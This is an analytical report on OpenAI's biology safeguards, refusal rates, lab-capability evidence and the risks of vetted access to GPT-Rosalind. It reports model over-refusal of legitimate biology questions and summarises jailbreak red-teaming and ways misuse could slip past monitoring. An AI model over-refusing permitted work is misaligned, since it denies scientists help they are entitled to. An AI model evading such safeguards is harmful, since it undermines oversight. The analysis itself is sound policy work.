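SecureBio also records refusals when it tests what models know about laboratory work. In April 2026, it tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external filters switched off. The model refused none of the questions on practical virology or basic molecular biology, and 0.1% of those about especially dangerous human pathogens. It refused 4.9% of the questions on World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of experts have.

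Earlier models refused more often. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions about dangerous pathogens, and both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions in World Class Bio. The pathogen questions are meant to be sensitive, so OpenAI may well have wanted the model to refuse them. World Class Bio covers a broad range of advanced biology, such as experimental design and comparisons between species, so refusing one question in six looks more like over-caution.

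SecureBio says its BioTIER result for GPT-5.4 included OpenAI's filters, and the same may be true of these tests. If so, the comparison fits LatchBio's finding that the filters stop far more than the model does. GPT-5.5's low refusal rates here would also be a poor guide to what its users experienced, because their version had the filters on.

*ABC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar but smaller result for GPT-5.4. In one task, models write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. Refusals on this task were rare, and only GPT-5.4 refused.

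### What OpenAI's own traffic could settle

Someone who asks GPT-6 Astra a short, general biology question can expect a proper answer about 19 times out of 20, or more often if the subject is far from pathogens. The evidence is older for the long tasks that led to many of the 2026 complaints. LatchBio tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since changed both the models and the filters. OpenAI's added caution could have caused the safeguards to stop more harmless long tasks on Astra, but better filters could have reduced the number.

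Even less is known about accounts that OpenAI has placed under stricter rules. OpenAI reports that Astra handles 97.7% of dual-use prompts safely at its stricter setting, but that score does not measure how many harmless requests the setting refuses. A biologist who has already set off several warnings might get far fewer answers than the benchmarks suggest.

OpenAI could settle much of this with data it already has. It could ask independent biologists to label a random sample of the biology responses it blocked last month, which would show what share of the blocks were mistakes. To find the chance that a harmless question is blocked, it would also need a random sample of all biology requests, including those that went through. Separate results for ChatGPT, Codex and the API would show whether the safeguards disrupt long tasks more. Publishing a few overall percentages would probably help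 an attacker very little.

Even this could not show how many blocked people were harmless, because the reviewers would see only the conversations. The trusted-access programmes offer a partial solution. Once OpenAI has approved an organisation, it knows much more about what the organisation's scientists were trying to do, and with their permission it could review what its safeguards had blocked before the approval.

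## What can scientists do with these models?

OpenAI's models have improved routine laboratory methods, designed proteins that bind to their targets, and searched large datasets for leads worth testing. Most of this evidence is early and comes from OpenAI or its partners, and nearly all of it concerns harmless biology, where the safeguards should matter least. Much less is known about what a virologist would gain from the answers OpenAI withholds.

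### A 79-fold improvement in cloning

In molecular cloning, a routine lab procedure, scientists join pieces of DNA and put the result into bacteria, which copy it. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 improved one cloning protocol so that scientists recovered 79 times as many clones with the correct sequence from the same amount of starting DNA.

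OpenAI ran the study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The task was to insert the gene for a fluorescent protein into a common plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy. To improve the reaction that joins the DNA, the researchers used a loop:

1. GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the reaction.
2. Scientists carried them out and compared the number of bacterial colonies with the number from the standard protocol.
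3. The best results went back to GPT-5, which proposed the next batch.

The scientists repeated this for five rounds and 44 reactions. The prompts were fixed, and the scientists gave no guidance beyond clarifying questions, so any new ideas came from the model. For the second stage, getting the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 procedures in a single round, and the scientists kept the best one.

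Most of the gain came from a simple change to that second stage. GPT-5 suggested concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. Biologists usually avoid handling these cells so roughly because they consider them fragile, but the cells tolerated it and efficiency rose 36-fold. The best new joining reaction, which adds two proteins to the mixture, raised efficiency 2.6-fold.

GPT-5 had also changed the temperatures and timing, so the researchers checked whether the two proteins were responsible for the smaller gain. The reaction did better than the standard protocol only when it included both proteins, and it did worse with just one.

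The first screens tested each version once, so a chance result could easily be mistaken for a real improvement. When the researchers retested the top eight joining reactions, many of the gains shrank, but one from the fifth round held up. The final figures come from three independent experiments by the same team. A robot repeated an earlier version of the protocol and got a 2.1-fold improvement, close to the 2.4-fold that people achieved, although it produced only about a tenth as many colonies. OpenAI reports no replication by an outside laboratory and describes the gains as specific to this set-up.

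Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, had wondered whether GPT-5 would only repeat published research. He concluded that it went "meaningfully beyond that". Miles Wang of OpenAI called the result a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough". That seems about right, since other scientists had already reported a similar way of concentrating cells at an earlier step, and OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining reaction to replace the simpler standard method for most purposes.

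OpenAI limited the scope of the task and chose a harmless system because of the biosecurity implications. It does not say whether GPT-5 ran with the public safeguards on. A public user could probably have got the advice about concentrating the cells, since it is general advice about handling bacteria. The complete protocol might sometimes have been harder to get, given the complaints that year about blocked protocols.

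### Cheaper protein from a robotic laboratory

Two months later, OpenAI reported a much larger experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the cost of a fluorescent test protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. The yield also rose by 27%.

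GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, and software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, let the reactions run and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to design more plates. In six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The researchers found fundamental errors in only two of the 480 plates in the main series. In one, a mistake in converting units left every well with only two sugars from GPT-5's list of ingredients, and no protein formed.

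It is hard to separate GPT-5's contribution to the saving from that of the laboratory and its staff. Ginkgo's employees wrote the robots' instructions and bought the new ingredients GPT-5 proposed. Early on, repeat measurements of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, and staff had to adjust the stock solutions to bring the typical variation down to 17%.

The largest jump came halfway through, when the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the preprint describing the previous record. They had also just improved the DNA and the lysate (the cell contents), so the gains are hard to attribute precisely, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out. GPT-5 deserves some of the credit, because it had proposed several of the ingredients behind the previous record before it had the preprint.

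A rough calculation from the published costs puts a litre of the reaction at about $1,676 with the old recipe and about $1,283 with the cheapest new one. Roughly four-fifths of that saving came from using less lysate and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. The six best recipes all use the same amounts of these two ingredients, and Smith and colleagues list those amounts as standard, so the staff probably chose them. If so, GPT-5's main contribution was to find mixtures that made more protein from less of the expensive material, which is still useful.

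Smith and colleagues do not report a comparison in which the same robots followed a conventional search program instead of GPT-5, which would have helped show how much GPT-5 contributed. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's Jason Kelly, attributes the result to experiments that ran around the clock and shared data across about a hundred hypotheses, rather than to superior intelligence. Kelly has a commercial interest in this explanation because Ginkgo sells automated laboratory work, but the scale of the experiment makes it plausible.

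The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. The researchers tried one of their best mixtures on twelve more, and only six appeared on a standard gel. A second test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the study's reliance on one protein and one system as a limitation. Everyone who wrote the study had worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which funded it.

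This work probably did not need relaxed safeguards, because nothing in the mixture replicates itself and the test protein is harmless. The lack of a robotic laboratory would hold back most scientists who wanted to repeat the study.

### GPT-Rosalind's results at launch

When OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it published results from three tests. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, OpenAI claimed the best performance among models with published scores. *GPT-Rosalind Delivers Domain-Specific AI for Drug Discovery* reports a pass rate of 75.1%. This ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI's researchers have since described BixBench as mostly saturated, meaning the leading models do too well for the test to distinguish between them.

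GPT-Rosalind also beat GPT-5.4, then a recent mainline model, on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, which include searching the literature, working with DNA sequences and designing protocols. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because if each model were equally likely to win each task, GPT-Rosalind would win six or more tasks half the time. Its largest improvement was on CloningQA, which requires a complete design of the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment, so it may have had a real advantage on that task.

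For the third test, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences that GPT-Rosalind could not have memorised. The model had to predict how well sequences would function and generate new ones. OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 past scores from human experts. Its best-of-ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for generation.

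"Best of ten" means that the model made ten submissions and only the highest score counted. If a single attempt had a 20% chance of beating a certain expert, the best of ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance. Similarly, the highest of ten scores drawn at random from the human experts would land, on average, at about the 91st percentile. Ten runs of one model are probably more alike than ten experts, so this comparison is rough, but it makes the 84th percentile look much less remarkable. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each human score represents.

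A laboratory could benefit from ten attempts if it could test them all. If it could test only one, the typical score would be more useful than the best.

None of the three tests clearly required relaxed safeguards. GPT-5.4 was also tested on LABBench2, but OpenAI does not say whether the model's public filters were on. The Dyno comparison was with people, so it does not show whether a mainline model would have done just as well.

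### Later versions and independent tests

OpenAI compared the June version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, directly with the mainline model it came from. The table shows OpenAI's scores on seven tests.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Long analyses of genomic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Applied research tasks (LifeSciBench) | 63.4% | 58.8% |
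| Predicting how changes affect real laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| Errors in scientists' unpublished protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% |
| Errors planted in published protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% |

The largest gains are on two of the tests about practical laboratory work. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to refuse less, and a refusal would normally count as a wrong answer, so some of these gains could come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. OpenAI does not separate the two effects.

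The last row is the closest to the virologist's problem with the failing culture. There the specialised model did slightly worse than the ordinary one, and both got nearly half of the questions wrong. Vetted access might let the virologist see a full answer, but answers to questions this hard would often be wrong. Access could still save time if suggestions were quick to check.

*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) gives more detail about applied research. The benchmark has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the available points. GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%. The figures in the table are much higher and closer to the models' average scores with partial credit (57.6% and 51.9%), so OpenAI probably used a different measure in June.

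GPT-Rosalind's advantage over GPT-5.5 was greatest in explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and critiquing work, but it was barely better at producing exact outputs such as DNA constructs. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with attached files or links, and real research usually involves files. Liu and colleagues caution that their scores do not directly estimate the effect on research.

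OpenAI developed LifeSciBench, and the comparison covers five models, none from Anthropic. *GeneBench-Pro*, a revised version of the test of long genomic analyses, allows more outside checking because its developers gave 50 unpublished problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently.

OpenAI has also been moving its tests closer to everyday research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a set of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, introduced in November 2026 because ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. Another new test measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). A model that made good predictions could help a laboratory decide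 which experiments to run first, though 21 results is a small sample.

OpenAI's general models can also do some specialised work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from 24 November, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bound to five targets. Binding is an early step towards a drug, and many proteins that bind are useless as medicines. But the result suggests that scientists may not need a gated model for this kind of design, at least when the target is harmless.

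### What vetted users have reported

The most developed result from a GPT-Rosalind partner comes from a mouse-brain study in which scientists disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes and measured the effects in about 7.7 million cells. Nearly 2,000 parallel copies of GPT-Rosalind then compared the measurements with the scientific literature in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). OpenAI worked on the project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research.

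The researchers estimated that a comparable review might take one person several months to a year, but they did not time anyone. Experts who did not know which system had written each report preferred the parallel version's report to one from a single copy of the model in 75% of comparisons. This preference does not establish that the explanations in those reports were correct.

One lead involves a gene linked to Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease. When the scientists disrupted the gene, other genes that help make cholesterol became more active. GPT-Rosalind generated a possible explanation involving cholesterol transport, which still needs laboratory testing. It is also unclear whether the project needed vetted access, because analysing mouse genes seems far from the high-risk category and the researchers compared GPT-Rosalind with itself, not with a mainline model.

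Other named users have mostly described plans. In OpenAI's June announcement, Mishal Patel of Novo Nordisk welcomed "the opportunity to explore" how the model could support drug discovery. Los Alamos National Laboratory was exploring the design of proteins and catalysts. In October, OpenAI also described how academic labs were using GPT-Rosalind. But no trusted-access customer appears to have publicly credited looser safeguards with a discovery confirmed by laboratory tests.

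The lack of a new drug after eight months means little, since OpenAI says it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from finding a target to US approval. Smaller benefits should appear much sooner. OpenAI could measure them by giving approved laboratories both the restricted and the less restricted version of a model and counting how many failed experiments each one helps them fix. Liu and colleagues call for studies in working laboratories to find out whether AI improves scientific productivity. A study of whether a model helps virologists fix failing cultures might take only a few weeks.

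## What risks does vetted access add?

Vetted access makes the safety of OpenAI's models depend partly on its customers' security. OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2025, when it listed its planned trusted access program among the risks that would remain despite ChatGPT agent's safeguards. It judged this risk to be "minimal".

OpenAI gave two reasons, which were that the access conditions would be strict and that its vetting would assess applicants' biosafety and security controls. Both are reasons to trust people when OpenAI admits them, but they provide much less assurance about what an approved scientist might do a year later, or who might be using that scientist's account by then.

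The judgement was also a forecast, because OpenAI was still building the programme and had no record of how customers behaved. It has since changed the vetting, and its two main application forms no longer list biosafety controls among the criteria, so one of its original reasons may now be weaker. The programmes have also grown. In a September update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026), OpenAI said the specialised model was available to eligible organisations worldwide, and in October it began to sponsor access for academic labs.

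Adding users raises the risk even if the new ones are as trustworthy as the old ones. Suppose that each year one approved user in 100,000 either turns malicious or loses their account to someone who is. With 1,000 users, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 1%. With 20,000 users, it is about 18%. The rate is invented, and most of these people would never cause severe harm. OpenAI has not published the number of approved users, so outsiders can't do even this rough calculation with real figures.

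The meaning of "minimal" is also unclear. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that several experts see a similar problem across the field, where developers keep measuring what models can do without first deciding how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June 2026 as sufficient against severe harm. OpenAI gave no separate estimate of the risk from insiders or stolen accounts.

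Some of OpenAI's other reassurances from 2025 don't carry over to vetted users. For example, it thought people were unlikely to assemble something dangerous from many harmless-looking answers, because the novices in its test had gained little from ChatGPT agent. Those novices had no background in biology and used the product with its safeguards on. A vetted customer's staff are mostly trained scientists, and they see answers the safeguards would have withheld from the novices.

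### Helping novices and helping experts

OpenAI's 2025 threat model covers two pathways to harm, help to novices and direct help to experts. Both involve known biological threats.

Vetting works well against misuse by novices. A person with no scientific training and no employer in the life sciences is unlikely to pass an application that asks for an institution, a research purpose and someone accountable. Most of those who pass could use dangerous details if they wanted to, because they have laboratories, equipment and suppliers who know them, and they can often tell when the model is wrong.

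The ability to spot wrong answers may matter a great deal, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 got nearly half of OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions wrong. A novice who followed a wrong answer might lose months without knowing why, whereas a virologist with a failing culture, including one with bad intentions, could discard an implausible suggestion and test the next one.

By September 2026 OpenAI was describing two levels of risk, High for a novice pursuing a known pathogen and Critical for an expert pursuing a novel one. An expert who wants help with a known pathogen fits neither description exactly, yet this is probably the misuse that vetted access makes easiest. OpenAI does consider insiders, along with lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes and autonomous AI agents. It keeps its detailed scenarios private to avoid giving attackers ideas, so it may well have studied expert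 misuse of known pathogens more closely than its published summary suggests.

### How much do models help experts?

There is surprisingly little evidence on this, considering that experts are the people OpenAI is admitting.

The seven specialists who tried an unrestricted version of ChatGPT agent in 2025 rated its success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. It came close to a subject expert at explaining and troubleshooting protocols, but did less well at carrying out tasks itself, such as operating biological design software. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and critical judgement, which a typical vetted user already has.

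This was a survey of opinions after a few hours' use. It included no comparison with people working without the model, and nobody tested the model's advice in a laboratory. A separate group from Signature Science, a company that does national-security work in the life sciences, examined whether the model could help design new biological threats. The model combined published research effectively, but the group found that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

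Two controlled studies are consistent with the survey. In 2024 OpenAI gave tasks about creating biological threats to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Some had an unrestricted GPT-4 and others had only the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found a clearer effect in a 2026 trial of its models with 33 participants. Biologists with PhD-level training earned about 64% of the available marks with a model's help, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans contained flaws that kept graders from calling them fully viable.

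Both studies measured written work. NTI describes a randomised trial in which AI models gave novices no statistically significant help with bench work. In a smaller study it describes, novices with a model completed more of the work, but there were too few participants to rule out chance. There seems to be no comparable published study of experienced scientists, who are expensive to recruit and hard to keep in a trial for weeks.

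The novice results can't be used to estimate how much a model would help experts. Experts might gain less because they already know much of what the model would tell them, or more because they ask better questions and catch its mistakes. The limited data favours the second possibility, at least for planning on paper. Researchers could test this safely by giving trained virologists a difficult task with a harmless virus. Until they do, there isn't enough evidence to be confident that the added risk is either minimal or large.

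### Four ways vetted access could fail

Vetted access could lead to harm in four main ways, and OpenAI has at least one control for each.

| Route | Control meant to stop it | What could defeat the control |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious insider | Colleagues who can report concerns, and a named person who must act on them | The insider's questions resemble approved work |
| A stolen account | Secure logins, few permissions, and prompt notice to OpenAI | Nobody notices the theft |
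| A false application | Identity and business checks, and review of the proposed use | The organisation is real but hides its purpose |
| Drift beyond the approved use | Monitoring, and a duty to report changes | The approval is so broad that drift is hard to see |

### Insiders, and the anthrax letters of 2001

The best-known case of a suspected insider in biology predates AI chatbots. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010 and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence.

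That evidence included a genetic match between the spores in the letters and a flask in Ivins's care. In a 2011 review for the FBI, the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found weaknesses in the FBI's statistics and in how it had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared so much material unnoticed. The Justice Department also relied on circumstantial evidence, including records of unusual late-night work in the laboratory shortly before the letters were posted.

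If Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, as the US Justice Department concluded, he would have looked like an excellent candidate for trusted access. He had decades of experience, worked for a government laboratory and helped develop anthrax vaccines. Detailed questions about growing the bacterium would have matched his job, so a reviewer comparing them with an approved project would probably have seen nothing wrong.

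The remaining safeguard is the people around the insider. A panel of behavioural experts, which studied Ivins's psychiatric records with a federal court's permission, concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The information was available, but nobody had pursued it. OpenAI sensibly requires its customers to have reporting channels and somebody responsible for insider threats, but these work only if colleagues recognise a problem and the person in charge follows it up. The US government tightened its own checks after the anthrax attacks, when a 2002 law introduced FBI risk assessments of people who handle dangerous pathogens.

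Whoever sent the anthrax letters needed no AI and already had the anthrax, which a language model cannot supply. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a less restricted model would add, though it is a reason to doubt that an institution's good standing guarantees the good intentions of everyone in it.

### Stolen accounts

A stolen account could undo the main benefit of vetting by giving an outsider, even a novice, a trusted scientist's permissions. OpenAI studied account takeover as one of the vulnerabilities for ChatGPT agent. It also warned in its 2026 cybersecurity threat model that compromised accounts and use beyond the approved scope create risk among trusted users. That warning seems to apply equally to biology.

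In cybersecurity, OpenAI requires individuals to turn on Advanced Account Security before they can use its less restricted trusted configuration. OpenAI mentions no such requirement in its description of Trusted Access for Biology Research. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI requires "strong identity and access management" but lets the customer choose the method. Extending the cybersecurity rule to biology would be an easy improvement and unlikely to bother many scientists.

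Restricted access can fail quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic offered a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to vetted cybersecurity partners. NTI notes reports that unauthorised users gained access within days of the announcement. The reports suggest that limiting access to a short list of approved partners doesn't guarantee that others are kept out, though they concern another company's programme in another field and don't show that OpenAI's accounts are insecure.

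The lack of real-time blocking in GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would have helped someone who had stolen an account. FAR.AI, a research organisation that spent 40 hours attacking ChatGPT agent's safeguards in 2025, found that they depended heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. Removing live blocking therefore removes an important protection. But OpenAI thinks an attacker would need tailored help many times over. If so, a thief who lost the account after one evening would gain much less than one who kept it for two months, and learning of a theft early would help OpenAI considerably.

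Stronger public safeguards could also make vetted accounts more attractive to thieves, because someone who finds ChatGPT hard to trick has more reason to look for an account with fewer restrictions.

### False applications

OpenAI checks that applicants outside government are real businesses and that someone can be held responsible for them. This should stop most people who invent a company, but it is much less useful against a real research institute with laboratories, qualified staff and an undisclosed second purpose.

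OpenAI lists state programmes among possible attackers, and an institute working for one could meet nearly every condition on the forms. It would have a security department and a named lead, but its reporting channels would be worthless because employees would be reporting the work to the people who ordered it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI says it is also limiting access for organisations and places it considers high-risk. Its compliance screening for GPT-Rosalind may do something similar.

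A hostile government may not need the model's help, since it can hire virologists and let them work for years. Small groups without their own experts would gain more from a false application, but they are also the applicants that business checks are most likely to catch.

### Drift beyond the approved use

The last route need not involve anyone malicious. The small vaccine company might win approval for work on a weakened virus, then start working on a more dangerous relative because a funder asks. The scientists would still be making vaccines, so they might not think to tell OpenAI. The main dangers are an accident and risky work that nobody with the right expertise has reviewed.

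OpenAI looks for use that is "materially inconsistent" with a customer's approved purpose, but such use is harder to detect when the purpose is broad. Almost anything in virology could fit an approval for "vaccine research", whereas a question about a different pathogen stands out if the approval covers only one virus and two methods. OpenAI could reduce this risk by approving specific projects and reviewing them every few months, although scientists would then have to ask permission each time their results took them beyond the approved project.

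Drift can also be deliberate. OpenAI recognises in its cybersecurity threat model that a user can combine individually permitted steps, spread over several sessions and accounts, into something harmful. A scientist with a legitimate project could do the same in biology, and each request might look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only that request.

### What still limits the danger

OpenAI's main reply is that trusted access never includes weaponization. OpenAI keeps that limit in both the Special Access Program and GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

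OpenAI has mapped the steps that an attacker would have to complete. It calls a step critical if, among other things, failing at it would greatly slow or stop the attempt. If a model refuses to help with even one critical step, and the attacker can't complete it another way, the model's help with the other steps may be useless. But OpenAI also believes that one of the main obstacles is ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, which is dual use and is exactly what vetted customers want, and an expert might need help only with that.

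Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much extra help the biology programmes release. OpenAI has published figures for cybersecurity, but its description of the biology programme gives none that are comparable. In cybersecurity, its trusted configuration, Daybreak Blue, raised GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% for programs that prove a software flaw can be exploited. With the same configuration, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate, wide-ranging cyber test. These results show that OpenAI opened one kind of cyber work almost completely and kept most of the rest closed.

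The second reply is that monitoring continues. For mainline models, OpenAI says trusted access permits narrowly scoped dual-use help and keeps some biology-specific blocks in place. In the June 2026 design, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had monitoring but no live blocking. Vetting does help reviewers, because they know who the customer is and what the project is supposed to be, which they have to guess for an anonymous ChatGPT user.

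OpenAI designed its monitoring of public users around the expectation that an attacker would have to keep asking about dangerous biology for weeks or months. That pattern is unusual enough among the public to be suspicious, but it is normal at a vaccine company. Reviewers would therefore have to look for subtler signs, such as an employee asking about a pathogen that nobody on the project studies, and these are harder to define and easier to miss. Reviewers may also have incomplete information, since OpenAI says the review process depends on how the customer has set up the model and what data is available.

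Finally, OpenAI can hold organisations to account by suspending access, demanding explanations and recovering some costs under the contract for mainline models. This gives employers a strong reason to be careful with passwords, staff changes and new projects. It would probably also deter an employee who expected to be caught and cared about the consequences. It would do little to deter someone who didn't expect to be caught or didn't care, and that person would already have the model's answers by the time OpenAI ended the contract.

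These protections make vetted access considerably safer than giving everyone the same answers. They seem strongest against outsiders and careless customers, and weakest against a skilled insider whose harmful questions look like part of their job. Such insiders are presumably very rare, but that is because scientists are generally honest and has little to do with OpenAI's controls.

### NTI's questions from 2025

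Soon after ChatGPT agent's launch, Teran called OpenAI's approach industry-leading but asked how well the protections would resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), how trusted access would balance research with security, what vetting would involve, and how quickly OpenAI would catch malicious users.

OpenAI has addressed jailbreaks in the most detail. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions of ChatGPT agent, each able to defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI patched all seven. In September 2026, it tested its models, without their outer safeguards, on a fixed set of attacks. Astra resisted 97.3% of the attacks seeking high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates the progress because the attacks were designed to beat earlier models, although half of them came from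 an attacking system that was not used to generate Astra's training data. OpenAI still thinks any model of this kind is likely to have some universal jailbreaks.

When Teran wrote, OpenAI had named only a few broad criteria for trusted access, such as biosafety and security controls and the intended use. It has since published more detailed criteria, contract terms and application forms. But it has not published anything that shows whether the vetting works, such as how many applications it rejected as fraudulent or how often it withdrew access. Outside biosecurity specialists could help test this by submitting fictitious applications, with the agreement of OpenAI's leadership, to see how many are approved.

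In balancing research and security, OpenAI opened several programmes, dropped real-time blocking for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and kept the block on weaponization. It has not reported the results of these choices. Judging whether it chose well would require knowing what the vetted scientists achieved with the extra answers and how many security incidents they had.

The question of how quickly OpenAI catches malicious users is the least answered of the four. It may also be the most important for vetted access, because the June design for GPT-Rosalind relies on reviewers noticing misuse after the model has answered. The 24-hour reporting rule for mainline models helps only once somebody suspects a breach. OpenAI has not said how long a breach typically goes unnoticed, or how long its reviewers take to act on a warning.

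## Is tiered access a better balance than one rule for everyone?

Tiered access is probably a better balance than a single rule, but OpenAI's version, which admits only organisations, is harder to defend than tiers in general. Under a single rule, OpenAI must either give detailed dual-use answers to everyone, including the few people who want to cause harm, or withhold them from every scientist. Tiers let it treat the two groups differently, but it will turn away some honest people and occasionally admit a dangerous one. Whether the benefits outweigh those errors depends mostly on how well the vetting distinguishes between the two groups.

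### A model with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people use ChatGPT for biology and 10 of them are malicious. OpenAI could restrict dual-use answers for everyone, allow them for everyone, or vet people in one of two ways. Strict vetting of institutions would admit 50,000 legitimate users and give each malicious user a 1% chance of getting in. A looser tier for individuals would admit 600,000 legitimate users, including those 50,000, and give each malicious user a 5% chance.

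| Rule | Legitimate users with full answers | Expected malicious users with full answers | Chance of admitting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Strict vetting | 50,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Looser individual tier | 600,000 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Open to everyone | 999,990 | 10 | 100% |

Moving from strict vetting to the looser tier helps 550,000 more people and adds 0.4 expected malicious users, or one for every 1.4 million additional people helped. Moving from the looser tier to open access adds one malicious user for every 42,000 additional people helped. So the looser tier provides more than half the benefit of open access at a twentieth of the risk, if it really stops 95% of malicious users.

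The best rule also depends on how much harm a malicious user would do. If each legitimate user gains one unit and a malicious user with full answers causes a million units of harm on average, the looser tier comes out 100,000 units ahead of restricting everyone, and strict vetting comes out 50,000 behind. At two million units of harm, both tiers do worse than restricting everyone, so OpenAI should do that. At 10,000 units, it should give everyone full answers.

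In this version of the model, strict vetting is not the best choice at any level of harm, even though it is the closest of the four options to what OpenAI does. The strict check keeps out more malicious users than the looser one, but it also keeps out far more legitimate users. It passes 5% of legitimate users and 1% of malicious ones, while the looser check passes 60% and 5%. A legitimate user is therefore five times as likely as a malicious one to pass the strict check, but twelve times as likely to pass the looser one.

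The best argument for strict vetting is that some users gain much more than others. A student revising for an exam gets little from a corrected virus protocol, while the small vaccine company might save months. Suppose the 50,000 institutional users gain ten units each, the other 550,000 still gain one each, and a malicious user causes two million units of harm. Strict vetting then does 300,000 units better than restricting everyone, and the looser tier does only 50,000 better. With these admission rates, strict vetting can be the best rule only if institutional users gain more than 2.75 times as much as the rest.

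That condition seems plausible on average. But the virologist in Taiwan whose university can't afford a contract would presumably gain as much from a full answer as one at a drug company. The gain depends on a person's work, and an employer's contract with OpenAI is a poor measure of that.

### When the people admitted are experts

So far the model treats all malicious users as equally dangerous, which is probably wrong. The virologist Gustavo Palacios was among several people who told the New York Times that AI is much more dangerous when trained specialists misuse it, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Anthropic has described five cases of dual-use biological research with its Claude models, some linked to Iran. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the users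 were researchers and that Anthropic banned accounts. The work could have aided weapons development, but that doesn't prove anyone intended it to.

Suppose that a malicious expert with full answers does ten times as much harm as a malicious novice, and that anyone who passes strict vetting is an expert. The expected harm under strict vetting then equals that of one malicious novice (0.1 times 10). The effect on the looser tier's expected harm depends on who else that tier admits.

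If the extra people in the looser tier are novices, the tier's total harm equals that of 1.4 novices. This strengthens the case for it, because it serves twelve times as many legitimate users as the stricter tier with only 40% more harm. If the extra people are experts too, the total equals the harm of five novices, and the added harm is ten times what it was when everyone was given equal weight.

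People who propose vetting individual biologists usually have something closer to the second possibility in mind. A check of degrees, publications and grant numbers selects for competence, and competence makes a malicious person more dangerous. Ynetnews also mentions a physician in India whom police accused last year of plotting a poison attack for Islamic State. An investigator said the suspect had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches for guidance. A medical qualification would have helped the suspect pass a credential check.

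The model depends, though, on how much harm access adds. Giving an account to an expert who could do the same damage without ChatGPT adds little harm, and there is hardly any evidence on how much AI models help experienced scientists with lab work, so the factor of ten could be far too high or too low.

### Why not one rule?

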